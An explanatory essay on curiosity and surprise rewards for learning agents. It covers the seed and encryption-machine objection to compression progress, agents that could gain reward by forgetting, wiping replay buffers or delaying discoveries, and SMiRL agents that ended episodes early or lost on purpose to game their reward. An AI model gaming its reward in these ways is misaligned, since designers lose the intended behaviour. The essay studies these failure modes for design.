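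The agent's knowledge is accurate but useless for prediction. After 1,000 steps it knows the starting point to 1,000 binary digits, but those digits only describe where the system was. The current $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as it was at the start.

### A secret and its key

Compression progress handles these cases better. A sequence of die throws, shuffled decks or digits from the doubling map usually has no description much shorter than itself, so an agent rewarded for bits saved gets no reward for watching it, as with white noise. The objection to compression progress concerns data that look random now but later turn out to have a very short description.

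Steve Rayhawk raised the objection privately in 2009, and *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyzed it. The objection uses a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer sequence. The sequence looks like noise to anyone who lacks the seed and can't search for it. In Rayhawk's example, a seed of $n$ bits produces $2^n$ bits.

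With $n=20$, the sequence has 1,048,576 bits. The agent watches it, finds no pattern and stores it bit by bit. When it then reads the seed, it can replace the stored sequence with the 20-bit seed and the generator's code. If it already has the code, it saves 1,048,556 bits. For comparison, discovering that a coin lands heads nine times in ten would save about 557,000 bits on the same number of flips.

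An ideal Bayesian agent that knew the generator would gain at most 20 bits of information from all this, because there are only $2^{20}$ possible seeds. It would identify the seed from the first few dozen bits and predict the rest. Compression progress gives the limited agent more than 50,000 times as much, because it couldn't work out the seed itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, made a similar objection at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Schmidhuber had proposed compression progress as a goal for AI and expected it to produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied that an agent with this goal would instead build machines that choose a random key, encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros, and then reveal the key.

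This is nearly the same trick. A common kind of cipher generates a pseudorandom sequence from the key and flips a bit of the message wherever the sequence has a 1. If the message is all zeros, the encrypted message is the pseudorandom sequence itself. Yudkowsky added the machine, which can choose a new key and start again as often as the agent likes.

Such a machine also gives the agent close to the largest possible reward. An agent can't save more bits than it has stored, so if it starts by storing raw data, its total reward can't exceed the number of bits its sensors have taken in. Nearly all the bits the machine shows look random at first, but the agent can later compress them into a short key. Scientific data rarely allow such savings, because some are compressible from the start and some remain noise however long the scientist studies them.

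### Charging for computing time

Looks shows that the size of the reward depends on how the agent counts computing time. If computing time doesn't count, the agent can describe the sequence before reading the seed, using a program that tries every seed, keeps the one whose output matches a short stored opening of the sequence, and generates the rest. The stored opening takes up about as much space as the seed would, so reading the seed saves no space.

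*Driven by Compression Progress* also proposes a cost that includes time, in which saving one bit is worth as much as halving the running time:

$$\text{cost}=\text{program length in bits}+\log_2(\text{running time}).$$

Trying every seed takes about $n2^n$ steps, which count as $n+\log_2 n$ bits. Generating the sequence from a known seed takes about $2^n$ steps, which count as $n$ bits. Reading the seed therefore saves only $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 4 bits for a 20-bit seed.

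Looks doesn't regard this as a full answer. Compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power, and such an agent can't search all the seeds. The best description it can find is the raw data, so it gets the large reward.

This matters more with a longer seed. A capable agent would find a 20-bit seed before anyone revealed it, because trying all of them takes about 21 million steps, which is trivial for a modern computer. But Yudkowsky's machine could use a 128-bit key, which has about $3\times10^{38}$ possible values. The table extends Looks's calculation to longer keys, still with a sequence of 1,048,576 bits. The figures hold if the agent already has the generator's code, generating one bit takes one step, and no attack is faster than trying every key.

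| Key length in bits | Bits saved if time is free | Bits saved with the logarithmic charge | Bits saved if the agent can't run the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4 | 1,048,556 |
| 128 | 0 | 115 | 1,048,448 |
| 524,288 | 0 | about 524,000 | 524,288 |

The third column is based on a program that the agent could describe but, for a 128-bit key, never finish running. An agent that judges compressors by testing them on its history could not use that program as its baseline. Even in theory, the logarithmic charge keeps the reward small only when the sequence is far longer than its seed, as in Looks's calculation. In the last row, the key is half as long as the sequence, so searching for it counts for as many bits as storing the whole sequence, and revealing it halves that number.

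### Do Schmidhuber's answers meet the objection?

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, thanks Looks among others for comments but doesn't directly answer the seed objection. Several parts of the theory bear on it, including the claim that the reward disappears once there is nothing new to learn. The reward from any one encrypted message does disappear this way, but the machine always has another message to learn from.

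Schmidhuber also assumes that the environment is "benign enough" for curiosity to help with outside goals, and argues that experience of the real world supports this. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that studies what it finds, since falling apples and planets follow useful regularities. It is less reliable for an agent that can build things, because that agent partly determines which regularities its environment contains.

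The theory can't simply forbid agents to make their own puzzles either, because it is meant to explain composers and painters as well as physicists, and Schmidhuber wants agents to create new patterns as well as find them. In one of the paper's examples, red boxes each hold a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes are full of white noise. The agent should learn to open the next red box. An endless supply of red boxes would keep it busy forever, which Schmidhuber would count as success. Measured in bits saved, an encryption machine that reveals its keys would reward the agent in the same way as the red boxes.

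A stricter definition of the compressor might help. *Driven by Compression Progress* treats the compressor as a program that reproduces the whole history, and measures it by its length. The agent has to write each new key into that program, so each key produces a better compressor and a new reward. If the compressor were instead a general routine that had learned from the first message to look for a key elsewhere in the history, it would find the second key without changing, so there would be no improvement and no reward. This would block the simplest version of the trick. But the machine could print the next key backwards, split it between two pictures or change the cipher. The agent would then need to learn only a small addition to its routine to save another million bits.

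Herrmann and Schmidhuber develop the theory by defining interestingness as the progress an agent can expect from further effort. They say compression progress measures interest too late, after the agent has already made the effort. They also ask whether past progress predicts this expected progress.

Their main tool is $K^r(x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the data $x$ within $r$ steps. As $r$ grows, this length stays level or falls, and they treat each fall as a discovery that extra computing time makes possible. But $r$ counts only the time to run the program, not the time to find it. For the sequence from a 20-bit seed, the length drops as soon as $r$ is large enough to generate the sequence, because the shortest program can contain the seed. The sequence looks random to a limited agent because of the work needed to find the seed, which $K^r(x)$ leaves out.

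Herrmann and Schmidhuber proved that, for two standard ways of assigning prior probabilities to data, the chance that the data's description will shrink again falls exponentially with the time since it last shrank, measured on a special scale of computing time. The length prior favors short strings, while the algorithmic prior favors strings that short programs produce. If the description could still shrink by another 100 bits, the expected progress is about 2,500 times as large under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior. Under a third prior, the speed prior, which also penalizes long running times, almost no further progress is expected.

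They tested the idea in three simple computing systems by running every program up to a certain length for up to 100,000 steps. That meant about 120 million programs in one system, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third. In all three, recent progress predicted more progress, and the average amount still to come fell towards zero as the time since the last progress grew.

By this rule, an agent should soon give up on an encrypted message that shows no progress. But an agent that used the rule to choose between sources of data would have good reason to return to the machine, because each revealed key is a large and recent success. The theorems concern further computation on fixed data, so they don't show that an agent would behave this way. However, Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest using the time since an agent last made substantial progress on its data or tasks as a practical guide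 to what it should study.

Their account of new data fits the objection even more closely. They distinguish new data that are random relative to what the agent has stored, new data with patterns of their own, and new data that make the stored data easier to describe. They consider the last kind the most interesting, and a revealed key belongs to it. The key is a short random string, but once the agent has it, describing a million stored bits takes almost no further information.

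Herrmann and Schmidhuber also consider the complaint that their measure ignores what the data are about. They answer that a more experienced agent can take content into account by using a different prior, for instance by expecting steady progress on mathematical proofs and little on noise. This would improve the agent's forecasts, but an agent that forecasts correctly would still expect the encryption machine to deliver a million bits with every key. Changing the prior therefore doesn't answer the objection, which is about how valuable the progress is, not how much of it the agent expects.

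### Paying only for data that matter

Looks's own proposal deals with worth directly. In weighted compression progress, the designer gives different data different weights. Pseudorandom sequences get a weight of zero, while books and pictures of faces get positive weights. One way to write this, with $L_i$ for the bits needed to encode the data of kind $i$ and $w_i$ for their weight, is

$$r_{\text{weighted}}=\sum_i w_i\big(L_i^{\text{old}}-L_i^{\text{new}}\big).$$

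Looks calls the weighted principle less elegant but perhaps more practical, and thinks it describes people better. Most people would find the seed example very dull, even though the saving is enormous. They care about faces and personal relationships, and Looks argues that even music and mathematics matter to us because they come from bodily experience.

Looks adds that people discount future rewards in a way that makes them choose small early rewards over larger later ones, so they tend to prefer experiences that limit how fast they can use up the pleasure. On this account, a good detective story, which is also a manufactured secret, has an advantage over an encrypted stream of zeros because it concerns people and because the writer controls when the clues appear.

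The weights would stop an agent from encrypting zeros but might not stop it from encrypting photographs of faces. Suppose a raw photograph of a face takes up a million bits, and the agent's compressor, already well trained on faces, reduces it to 100,000. If the agent sees the photograph directly, its compressor doesn't improve and it gets no reward. If a machine shows it the encrypted photograph first and the key afterwards, it stores a million bits and then saves about 900,000, all now recognizable as data about a face, even though it has learned nothing new about faces. The designer could apply the weights to the data as they first appear, so that anything that looks like noise earns no reward, but then a scientist's discovery of order in apparently random measurements would earn none either.

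A designer could avoid this by testing both compressors on a fixed collection of data that the agent can't add to. Encrypting photographs would then bring no reward unless it improved the compression of the collection. But the agent would also have no reason to study anything outside the collection.

A newer theory suggests rewarding structure instead of saved bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides the information in data into what looks random to an observer with limited computing time, called time-bounded entropy, and what that observer can learn as structure, called epiplexity. The paper proves that the output of a cryptographically secure generator has nearly the maximum possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

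On this measure, revealing the seed removes almost all of the million bits of apparent randomness but adds almost no structure. An agent rewarded for gains in epiplexity should therefore ignore the seed. It should also ignore an encrypted photograph of a familiar kind, since decoding it would reveal hardly any structure the agent didn't already have. Both predictions follow from the definitions and haven't been tested in an agent.

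Even this reward might not run out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows that epiplexity can grow without limit, although its proof guarantees only logarithmic growth, far slower than that seen in some natural data. An agent that could build a source of new structure would still have a reason to do so, even if no one had a use for what it learned.

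## Can an agent earn more by forgetting or damaging its world model?

An agent could also collect reward without making new unknowns, by forgetting something it knew and learning it again. This raises its total reward only if forgetting lowers the reward by less than relearning raises it.

Suppose the world model predicts a certain room with an error of 1.0. Training on a visit cuts the error to 0.2, and forgetting then returns it to 1.0. Here are four ways to reward learning progress over this cycle:

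| Reward | For learning | For forgetting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Progress with losses ignored | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Absolute progress | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Signed progress, discounted at 0.9 per step | 0.8 | −0.72 | 0.08 |

An agent rewarded for absolute progress collects a reward of 16 over ten cycles, even though its world model ends no better than it started. A designer who clips negative rewards to zero ignores losses, perhaps unintentionally.

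The small positive total in the last row arises because the charge for forgetting comes one step after the reward for learning. But it gives the agent no reason to forget. An agent that already knows the room would lose 0.8 now to regain 0.72 a step later. Starting from ignorance, an agent that repeats the cycle forever collects a discounted total of 0.42, while one that learns the room and remembers it collects 0.8. With $e_t$ for the error at step $t$, the general rule is

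$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(e_t-e_{t+1})=e_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}e_t.$$

The last term is a weighted average of all later errors, so the agent does best by learning quickly and remembering. (A slightly different formula, known as potential-based shaping, would make the total the same whatever the agent did.)

### Forgetting a single bit

Information gain can reward an agent for repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same fact. Suppose a sealed box contains a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The agent looks inside and earns 1 bit. If it then forgets and its belief returns to 50–50, a second look earns another bit. The reward is the divergence of new beliefs from old, which is never negative, so forgetting never subtracts from it.

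Applying the same formula to forgetting would make things worse. Say the agent is 99% sure of the answer after looking. It would earn 0.92 bits for learning the answer and 2.33 bits for forgetting it. If it had been completely certain, the reward for forgetting would be infinite. The squared-change reward did well in Viteri and colleagues' comparison of agents that remember everything, but it would give an agent that becomes certain 0.5 for learning the bit and another 0.5 for forgetting it.

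If the reward is the fall in entropy, the agent gains 1 bit for learning and loses 1 bit for forgetting, so its total over the cycle is zero. This works only if the designer compares the entropy after each look with the entropy after the previous look. Comparing the entropy just before and just after each look would miss the forgetting between looks, and the agent would again collect 1 bit every time.

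Prior entropy limits information gain only for agents that follow Bayes' rule and remember what they have learned, so it doesn't stop an agent from earning more by forgetting. An agent about to forget the answer breaks Bayes' rule, because its belief will return to 50–50 whatever the box contains.

Even for an agent that never forgets, the sum of the gains can differ from how far its beliefs have moved overall. In *Planning to Be Surprised*, Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) gave a Bayesian learner 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes. The sum of the gains rose steadily, because no gain can be negative. The divergence of the learner's current beliefs from its original ones went up and down, because some samples moved the beliefs back towards where they started. If the reward were the change in this divergence, the agent would also lose reward for forgetting the bit.

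### Losses in the next room

Signed progress protects against the cycle only if the designer measures the losses. Most learning-progress rewards measure the world model's accuracy only on what the agent is currently observing, so they miss any damage to its predictions about other places.

Suppose training a model on either of two rooms, A and B, completely overwrites what it learned about the other. If an agent walks back and forth between them, the model's error is 1.0 each time the agent arrives and falls to 0.2 before it leaves, so the agent earns 0.8 per visit. Its reward is signed, so an increase in error would reduce it, but the error for each room rises only while the agent is in the other one.

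*Curiosity-Critic* criticizes earlier rewards on this ground, since they give an agent no reason to protect what its model has already learned. In the two-room example, the whole-history reward that it starts from charges for some of the forgetting but not all of it:

| Visit | Current room only | Whole history | Each room counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (room A) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 (room B) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
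| 3 (room A) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 (room B) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

On the third visit, the history contains room A twice and room B once. The model improves on both copies of A and gets worse on B, for a net reward of 0.8. After 100 visits, the forgetful agent has earned 40, while an agent whose model could hold both rooms would have earned 1.6 and then nothing. With rewards discounted at 0.9 per step, the forgetful agent still earns more over an endless run, 4.2 compared with 1.5. If each room is counted only once, however often the agent visits it, the forgetful agent earns just 0.8 in total and loses its advantage.

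In practice, Bhaskara and Wang's agents receive as reward only the current error minus the critic's estimate of the noise floor. If the error in a forgotten room has risen to 1 and the critic's estimate is still 0.2, the agent earns the full 0.8 each time it returns and is never penalized for forgetting.

The LPM method of Hou and colleagues differs here because it compares the current error with an estimate of the error before the last update. Suppose the dynamics model has forgotten a room and its error there has risen to 1.0, but the error model still predicts the old error of 0.2. When the agent returns, its reward is $\ln 0.2-\ln 1.0\approx-1.6$. Relearning the room can then earn about 1.6, so the total reward for the cycle is roughly zero. But the error model trains on a fixed-size queue of recent experience. After a long absence, the queue may contain nothing from that room, and the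 error model may have forgotten it too. The agent would then avoid the negative reward and could still collect the reward for relearning.

### Ways to become ignorant again

An agent can overwrite old knowledge, as in the two rooms, without access to its own memory. A neural network stores what it has learned about different places in shared weights, so long training on one place can spoil its predictions about another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An agent that chooses where to go also chooses what its model trains on, so it has some influence over what the model forgets.

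Discarding stored experience is a faster way to forget. Many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past observations that they train on repeatedly. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation (2023)* describes a test in which the experimenters put an object into the environment after 500,000 steps and removed it after 1.5 million. The world model showed no sign of forgetting the object as long as the agent kept its large buffer. When the experimenters emptied the buffer as they removed the object, the model's error on the object rose sharply. An agent able to empty its own buffer could raise its model's error in the same way.

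An agent could also earn more by starting with a needlessly poor model. Total signed progress on a fixed test cannot exceed the initial error, so a larger initial error allows more reward. An agent that has narrowed eight possible worlds down to two can expect at most 1 more bit of information gain, but it could expect up to 3 bits if it could discard that knowledge before its rewards began.

An agent rewarded for compression progress can similarly earn more by delaying a discovery. With the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, an agent that discovers the bias after 100 flips saves about 50 bits and then earns almost nothing. If it waits until it has stored a million flips, it saves about 531,000 bits. Without discounting, the agent does best to postpone the discovery for as long as it can. For an agent rewarded for raw prediction error, learning only lowers the reward, from 1.0 per visit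 to the room to 0.2.

### Forgetting in trained agents

Accidental forgetting does raise curiosity bonuses in practice. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studied agents with the RND bonus, which should shrink as an observation becomes familiar. Every episode of the game *Jamesbond* starts with the same picture, yet the bonus for that picture kept rising during training. The player can move in only one direction, so as the agent improved and survived longer, it saw more new scenes. The network therefore trained on more of these scenes between starts and forgot the opening picture.

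Hwang and colleagues isolated the cause in a 10-by-10 grid where each location showed its own fixed list of random numbers. The agent moved at random and couldn't return to the start within an episode. The bonus for the starting location kept falling when every episode lasted 200 steps, but it rose when each episode was ten steps longer than the last. Because the agent moved at random, it couldn't have been trying to forget, so the longer gaps between visits to the start were enough to cause the rise.

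They also recorded a *Jamesbond* episode and measured the bonus just before the player died. The bonus was lower after 60 million frames of training than after 20 million, but it had risen again by 100 million. The recorded pictures never changed, so the network must have lost some of what it had learned about them. The researchers suggest that the agent had begun to reach an ocean scene more often, and that training on this new scenery damaged what the network had learned about the old scenery.

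To test how much forgetting matters, the experimenters used a bonus they could control exactly. In a maze of six rooms, the agent earned one divided by the square root of the number of times it had seen the current observation, and the experimenters made these counts decay. Without decay, the agent reached an average task reward of about 0.6 within 10 million steps. With a decay of 0.05% per iteration it did worse, and with 0.1% it scored almost nothing. Even such a small decay matters because it stops the bonus for familiar places from fading away. At 0.1%, an observation that appears every 100 iterations keeps a count of about 10, so its bonus stays near 0.3 however long training lasts.

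Their fix, FARCuriosity, gives the agent several curiosity modules, each with its own trained network. When the current error is more than ten times its recent average, the agent usually stores its current module and starts a blank one. It brings back an old module when a new observation closely matches the one stored with that module. In *Jamesbond*, the bonus for the starting picture leveled off after about 30 million steps, and the agent scored 13,073 on average, compared with 2,946 for ordinary RND.

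An agent with no curiosity bonus scored 3,061 in the same game, so the forgetful bonus may have failed to help. Hwang and colleagues report that FARCuriosity beat RND in eight of 16 games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, its score fell from 210 to zero. In *Freeway*, the agent never started a second module, so the two methods were effectively the same, but they scored 25 and 21. Chance can therefore produce a difference of nearly a fifth in these three-run averages.

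FARCuriosity also creates a new opportunity for gaming. A blank module has learned nothing, so it gives a large bonus even for places that an earlier module had learned. An agent could seek out surprising events that trigger a blank module, then revisit those places by a route that doesn't bring the old module back. In *Tennis*, which has a fixed background, the agent created about 600 modules. This seems to be a side effect of the threshold for starting a module, since nothing indicates that the agent was trying to start them.

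### Why reward a loss at all?

In the first table, agents earn the most from forgetting under absolute progress, but designers have a good reason to use this measure. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot arm that chooses which of several skills to practice, such as pushing a cube or stacking one on another. The arm tests itself in about one episode in ten, and its learning progress on a skill is its success rate over recent tests minus its success rate over the tests before those. It usually chooses skills with probability proportional to the absolute value of this progress, and sometimes chooses at random, so it returns to skills it is losing as well as those it is gaining.

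In one run, the arm became less successful at picking up and placing a cube after about 80,000 episodes. This raised the absolute progress for that skill, so the arm practiced it more. Colas and colleagues couldn't trigger such forgetting at will, so they tested recovery with a simulated sensor fault that shifted the perceived position of one cube. Across ten trials, arms guided by absolute progress recovered 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for arms that chose skills at random.

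Absolute progress does no harm here because the arm isn't trained to maximize it. A fixed rule sets practice time based on measured progress. The policy that moves the arm is rewarded for reaching goals, so training doesn't reinforce movements for causing forgetting.

The rule could still waste time if practicing either of two skills kept making the agent forget the other. Suppose both skills' success rates swing by 0.8 while a third skill's improves by 0.05. The third skill would then get only about 3% of the practice that isn't chosen at random. Colas and colleagues recognize that a single network for every skill is prone to forgetting, and suggest using several networks for different groups of skills.

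*Intrinsic Motivation and Episodic Memories for Robot Exploration of High-Dimensional Sensory Spaces* (Schillaci, Pico Villalpando and colleagues, 2019) reports a stronger dependence on memory in a simulated farm robot. The robot moved a camera towards one of nine target images, usually choosing the target whose prediction error had changed most between attempts, whether up or down. Without a store of past experience, its networks forgot quickly and the curiosity system worked poorly. With a store of 160 or 320 samples, the prediction error fell over 5,000 steps, and the larger store did better.

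Forgetting may have hurt this robot in two ways, by making its predictions worse and by making targets look interesting only because their errors had risen again. Schillaci and colleagues didn't separate these effects. Comparing this robot with one that also had no store but chose targets at random would have shown how much of the damage came from the curiosity rule.

### Has any agent forgotten on purpose?

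No published experiment appears to show a trained agent forgetting in order to earn the bonus. In the experiments above, ordinary training or the experimenters caused the forgetting. Few researchers seem to have looked for deliberate forgetting, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that agents wouldn't do it.

Agents in training would probably struggle to discover that they can earn reward by overwriting what their world model has learned. The reward comes only when the agent returns and relearns, perhaps long after the behavior that caused the forgetting. If overwriting the model's knowledge of a room takes 500 steps, a later reward of 0.8 is worth only about 0.005 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent had an action that emptied its replay buffer or reset its world model, it could collect the reward within a few steps, and ordinary training could then strengthen that action.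 The policy would have to survive the reset, because an agent that forgot how to trigger the reset couldn't repeat it. Many agents already meet this condition because their policy and world model are separate networks.

Standard theories of ideal agents assume perfect memory, so the problem can't arise. Orseau and Ring drop that assumption in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* and treat memory as part of the environment, so an agent can change its memory only by acting on the world. They describe an environment that lets an agent's memory grow for a while, then removes the most recent half of the new part and alters the last remaining observation. The agent can't detect this from its memory alone, because every action recorded there is one it would have taken. It would therefore count a repeated discovery as new. With a trustworthy clock, the agent could detect the change because its record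 would be too short for the time that had passed.

Orseau and Ring's knowledge-seeking agent would have a reason to protect its memory if it understood that the memory could be erased. It is rewarded at every step for what it still knows, so forgetting would lower its total reward even if it later relearned everything. Its utility at each step is minus the probability that it originally gave to the whole history in its memory. Suppose it starts with eight equally likely deterministic worlds and finds out which one it is in. That history had a probability of 1/8, so the agent's utility is −1/8 per step. An empty history has a probability of 1, so erasing the memory would lower the utility to −1, and it would return to −1/8 only once the agent had relearned which world it was in.

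*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers environments that can read and rewrite the agent's program. Its knowledge-seeking agent behaves as intended even with access to a delusion box, which changes what the agent sees but leaves its memory intact. The result therefore doesn't show how an agent rewarded for each new discovery would use a device that erased its memory of earlier ones.

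## Do agents rewarded for avoiding surprise have the opposite faults?

Reversing the sign of a surprise reward removes the attraction to noise, because a noisy television now lowers the agent's reward at every step. The reversal also removes the reason to explore. An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise does best where nothing happens, and if it can't find such a place, it may create one by cutting itself off from its surroundings or tampering with its own inputs.

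### A reward for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to keep their surroundings familiar. The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". The agent starts each episode with an empty record and fits a simple probability model to the states it has visited so far. After each action it looks up how probable the new state was under that model, and the reward is the logarithm:

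$$r_t=\log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1}).$$

It then adds the new state to the record and refits the model. The policy takes the model's parameters $\theta_t$ and the number of steps taken as inputs, because the reward for a given state can change as the record grows.

In the falling-block game *Tetris*, the model stores how often a block has filled each cell of the board. If a cell was full in 10% of past frames, it adds $\ln 0.9\approx-0.11$ to the reward when it is empty and $\ln 0.1\approx-2.30$ when it is full. If each of the board's 40 cells is full 10% of the time, the reward averages −13.0 nats per frame. If each is full half the time, it averages −27.7. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the board nearly empty, which is also how a player survives in *Tetris*.

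This measure of surprise doesn't depend on the order of events. A world model can perfectly predict a light that alternates between on and off, but the light still gives a SMiRL agent 1 bit of surprise per step, since each state makes up half the record. The agent therefore avoids all variety, even variety it could predict.

An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise can still accept surprise now to avoid more later. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter, which is unfamiliar at first but then keeps out the changing weather. They tested this in a maze where enemies chase the agent and the doors to a safe room move between episodes. The trained agent searched for the doors, and its surprise was higher early in the episode, then much lower. But it discovered the safe room only when SMiRL was combined with a bonus for visiting rarely seen places, because with SMiRL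 alone it didn't explore enough.

### Disruptive and calm worlds

Berseth and colleagues chose environments where disorder grows unless the agent prevents it. *Tetris* pieces keep falling, enemies in the shooting game *Doom* throw fireballs, and a simulated two-legged robot has to stay upright on a cliff edge, on a moving treadmill, or on a pedestal while boxes fly at it. After 3,000 rounds of training on a small *Tetris* board, the agent played without losing, matching an agent trained directly on the task reward. It also learned to dodge fireballs, and the robot fell less often in all three settings.

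Agents with inverse-dynamics or RND bonuses did the reverse. In *Tetris* they built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. In the robot tasks they jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill. Compared with the agents that fired at walls, these falls are better evidence that a curiosity bonus can lead an agent to turn order into disorder.

To measure how disruptive an environment is, the team compared the entropy of the states that different agents visited. The estimates below are averages over three runs, and they can be negative when states take continuous values:

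| Game | Random actions | RND | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tetris* | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| *Doom* (one of two scenarios) | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| *Assault* | 181.8 | 193.1 | 124.9 |
| *Gravitar* | 167.8 | 198.6 | 141.3 |
| *Berzerk* | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
| *River Raid* | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

In *Tetris*, random play already produces almost as much disorder as seeking novelty, so only an agent that resists disorder has much to learn. In *Berzerk*, such an agent has little to learn, and the SMiRL agent barely improves on random play. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason. In *River Raid*, the agent's training failed even at its own objective, since it visited more varied states than the random agent.

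In a calm world, the best policy for an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise may be to do nothing. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes such an agent learning to stand still in a maze where nothing else moved. The same kind of agent learned something useful in a world of randomly moving butterflies. It learned to catch them, because a caught butterfly can no longer surprise it by moving.

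SMiRL agents also gamed the reward. In *Doom*, they ended episodes as soon as they could, which returned them to a familiar starting state, so the experimenters had to make the player invulnerable. In *Tetris*, an agent could stack its pieces in a single tower and lose quickly. The experimenters therefore cleared the board after a loss and continued the episode with the same record. The agent played flawlessly only after this change.

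The reward also depends on what the record contains at the start. When the record began with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its *Tetris* blocks into something closer to a checkerboard pattern. An agent that avoids surprise can therefore pursue almost any goal, depending on its initial expectations. A long-running argument about human minds also depends on the role of initial expectations.

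### The dark room

According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act and perceive in ways that minimize free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than their surprise. Predictive processing, a related family of theories, holds that the mind's basic aim is to reduce errors in its predictions. Critics ask why, if these theories are right, people and animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

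Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, answer in the form of a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston argues that surprise depends on a model. $H(s)$ is the entropy of the sensations themselves, and $H(s\mid m)$ is their average surprise under the model $m$ that an animal has inherited and learned. A dark room makes $H(s)$ small. But an animal that evolved to expect food, light and company finds the room surprising, so $H(s\mid m)$ is large and the animal leaves. Some cave species live in the dark, and their models presumably predict it.

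Thornton objects that this makes the theory too flexible. He imagines camera robots at a football ground that all minimize surprise but assign probabilities differently. One expects images made of blobs, sees a pink blob and does nothing. Another expects strong local texture and wanders until it finds a tartan flag. A third understands football, recognizes the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees. Unless the theory specifies which model an agent has, it is consistent with all three behaviors. Friston replies that evolution determines the model, because only one has the lowest average free energy in a given environment.

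Friston's answer also requires expectations that experience doesn't easily change. Suppose an agent expects to see darkness in 1% of its looks and holds this belief as firmly as if it had learned it from 100 earlier looks. Its first look at the dark room carries 6.6 bits of surprise. If it updates normally, after 98 dark looks it considers darkness and light equally likely. From then on, it would find the daylight outside more surprising than the room.

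*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) argues that hunger doesn't explain why an agent that avoids surprise would leave a dark room, because a person lying in the dark can predict growing hunger. Another answer is that people predict they won't linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone argue that this is either false or trivially true, since a suitable self-prediction could explain any behavior. They compare it with the behaviorist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty.

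They also ask why a thirsty person would drink. If the person predicts "I am drinking", drinking removes the prediction error, but so does dropping the prediction. Making "I drink when thirsty" impossible to revise won't solve this, because people on hunger strikes and religious fasts do revise such predictions.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that minds hold some favorable predictions, such as adequate blood sugar, with high confidence from birth, and act to fulfill these while revising others. Confidence can shift, so a hunger striker's political expectations can temporarily outweigh bodily ones. They argue that the theory is testable because, once a scientist specifies an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else has to follow.

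In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room so that it meets every bodily need. Most people would still leave. Optimistic predictions could explain this if they included seeing friends and going on hikes, but Sun and Firestone argue that calling those predictions optimistic already assumes that the person wants those things. They also point out that people try to stop some of their predictions from coming true. Someone who expects to drink too much may ask friends to intervene, whereas an agent that only minimized prediction error should drink more to make the prediction come true.

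The objection about hidden desires seems right, at least for artificial agents. A designer can get an agent out of the dark room by giving it fixed expectations of being elsewhere, but those expectations work as a goal, and choosing them well is as hard as choosing a reward.

### Does expected free energy bring back the die?

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, defend the theory differently. An agent that plans ahead has to minimize expected free energy, which includes a reward for information gain. For an observation $o$ and a hidden state $s$, a common form is

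$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \tilde p(o)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o)\,\|\,q(s)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the expected surprise of the observation under $\tilde p$, the agent's fixed preferences expressed as probabilities. The second is how much the observation is expected to change the agent's beliefs $q$ about the state. The agent picks the plan with the lowest $G$, so it may leave a dark room to learn something even though leaving raises its prediction error for a while.

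Sun and Firestone object that the defense leaves open how far ahead people plan, whether a day, a lifetime or longer. They add that people replay favorite songs even though they have little left to learn from them, and that a terminally ill person may still take an exciting trip.

Artificial agents have a further problem, because the information term can make a die endlessly rewarding again. Suppose an agent can sit in the dark or throw a fair die whose face it sees perfectly, and its preferences give darkness and each of the six faces a probability of 1/7. Darkness has a $G$ of $\ln 7\approx1.95$ nats. A throw is just as surprising but gives $\ln 6\approx1.79$ nats of information about the state, which leaves a $G$ of 0.15. The agent chooses the action with the lower $G$, so it keeps throwing the die.

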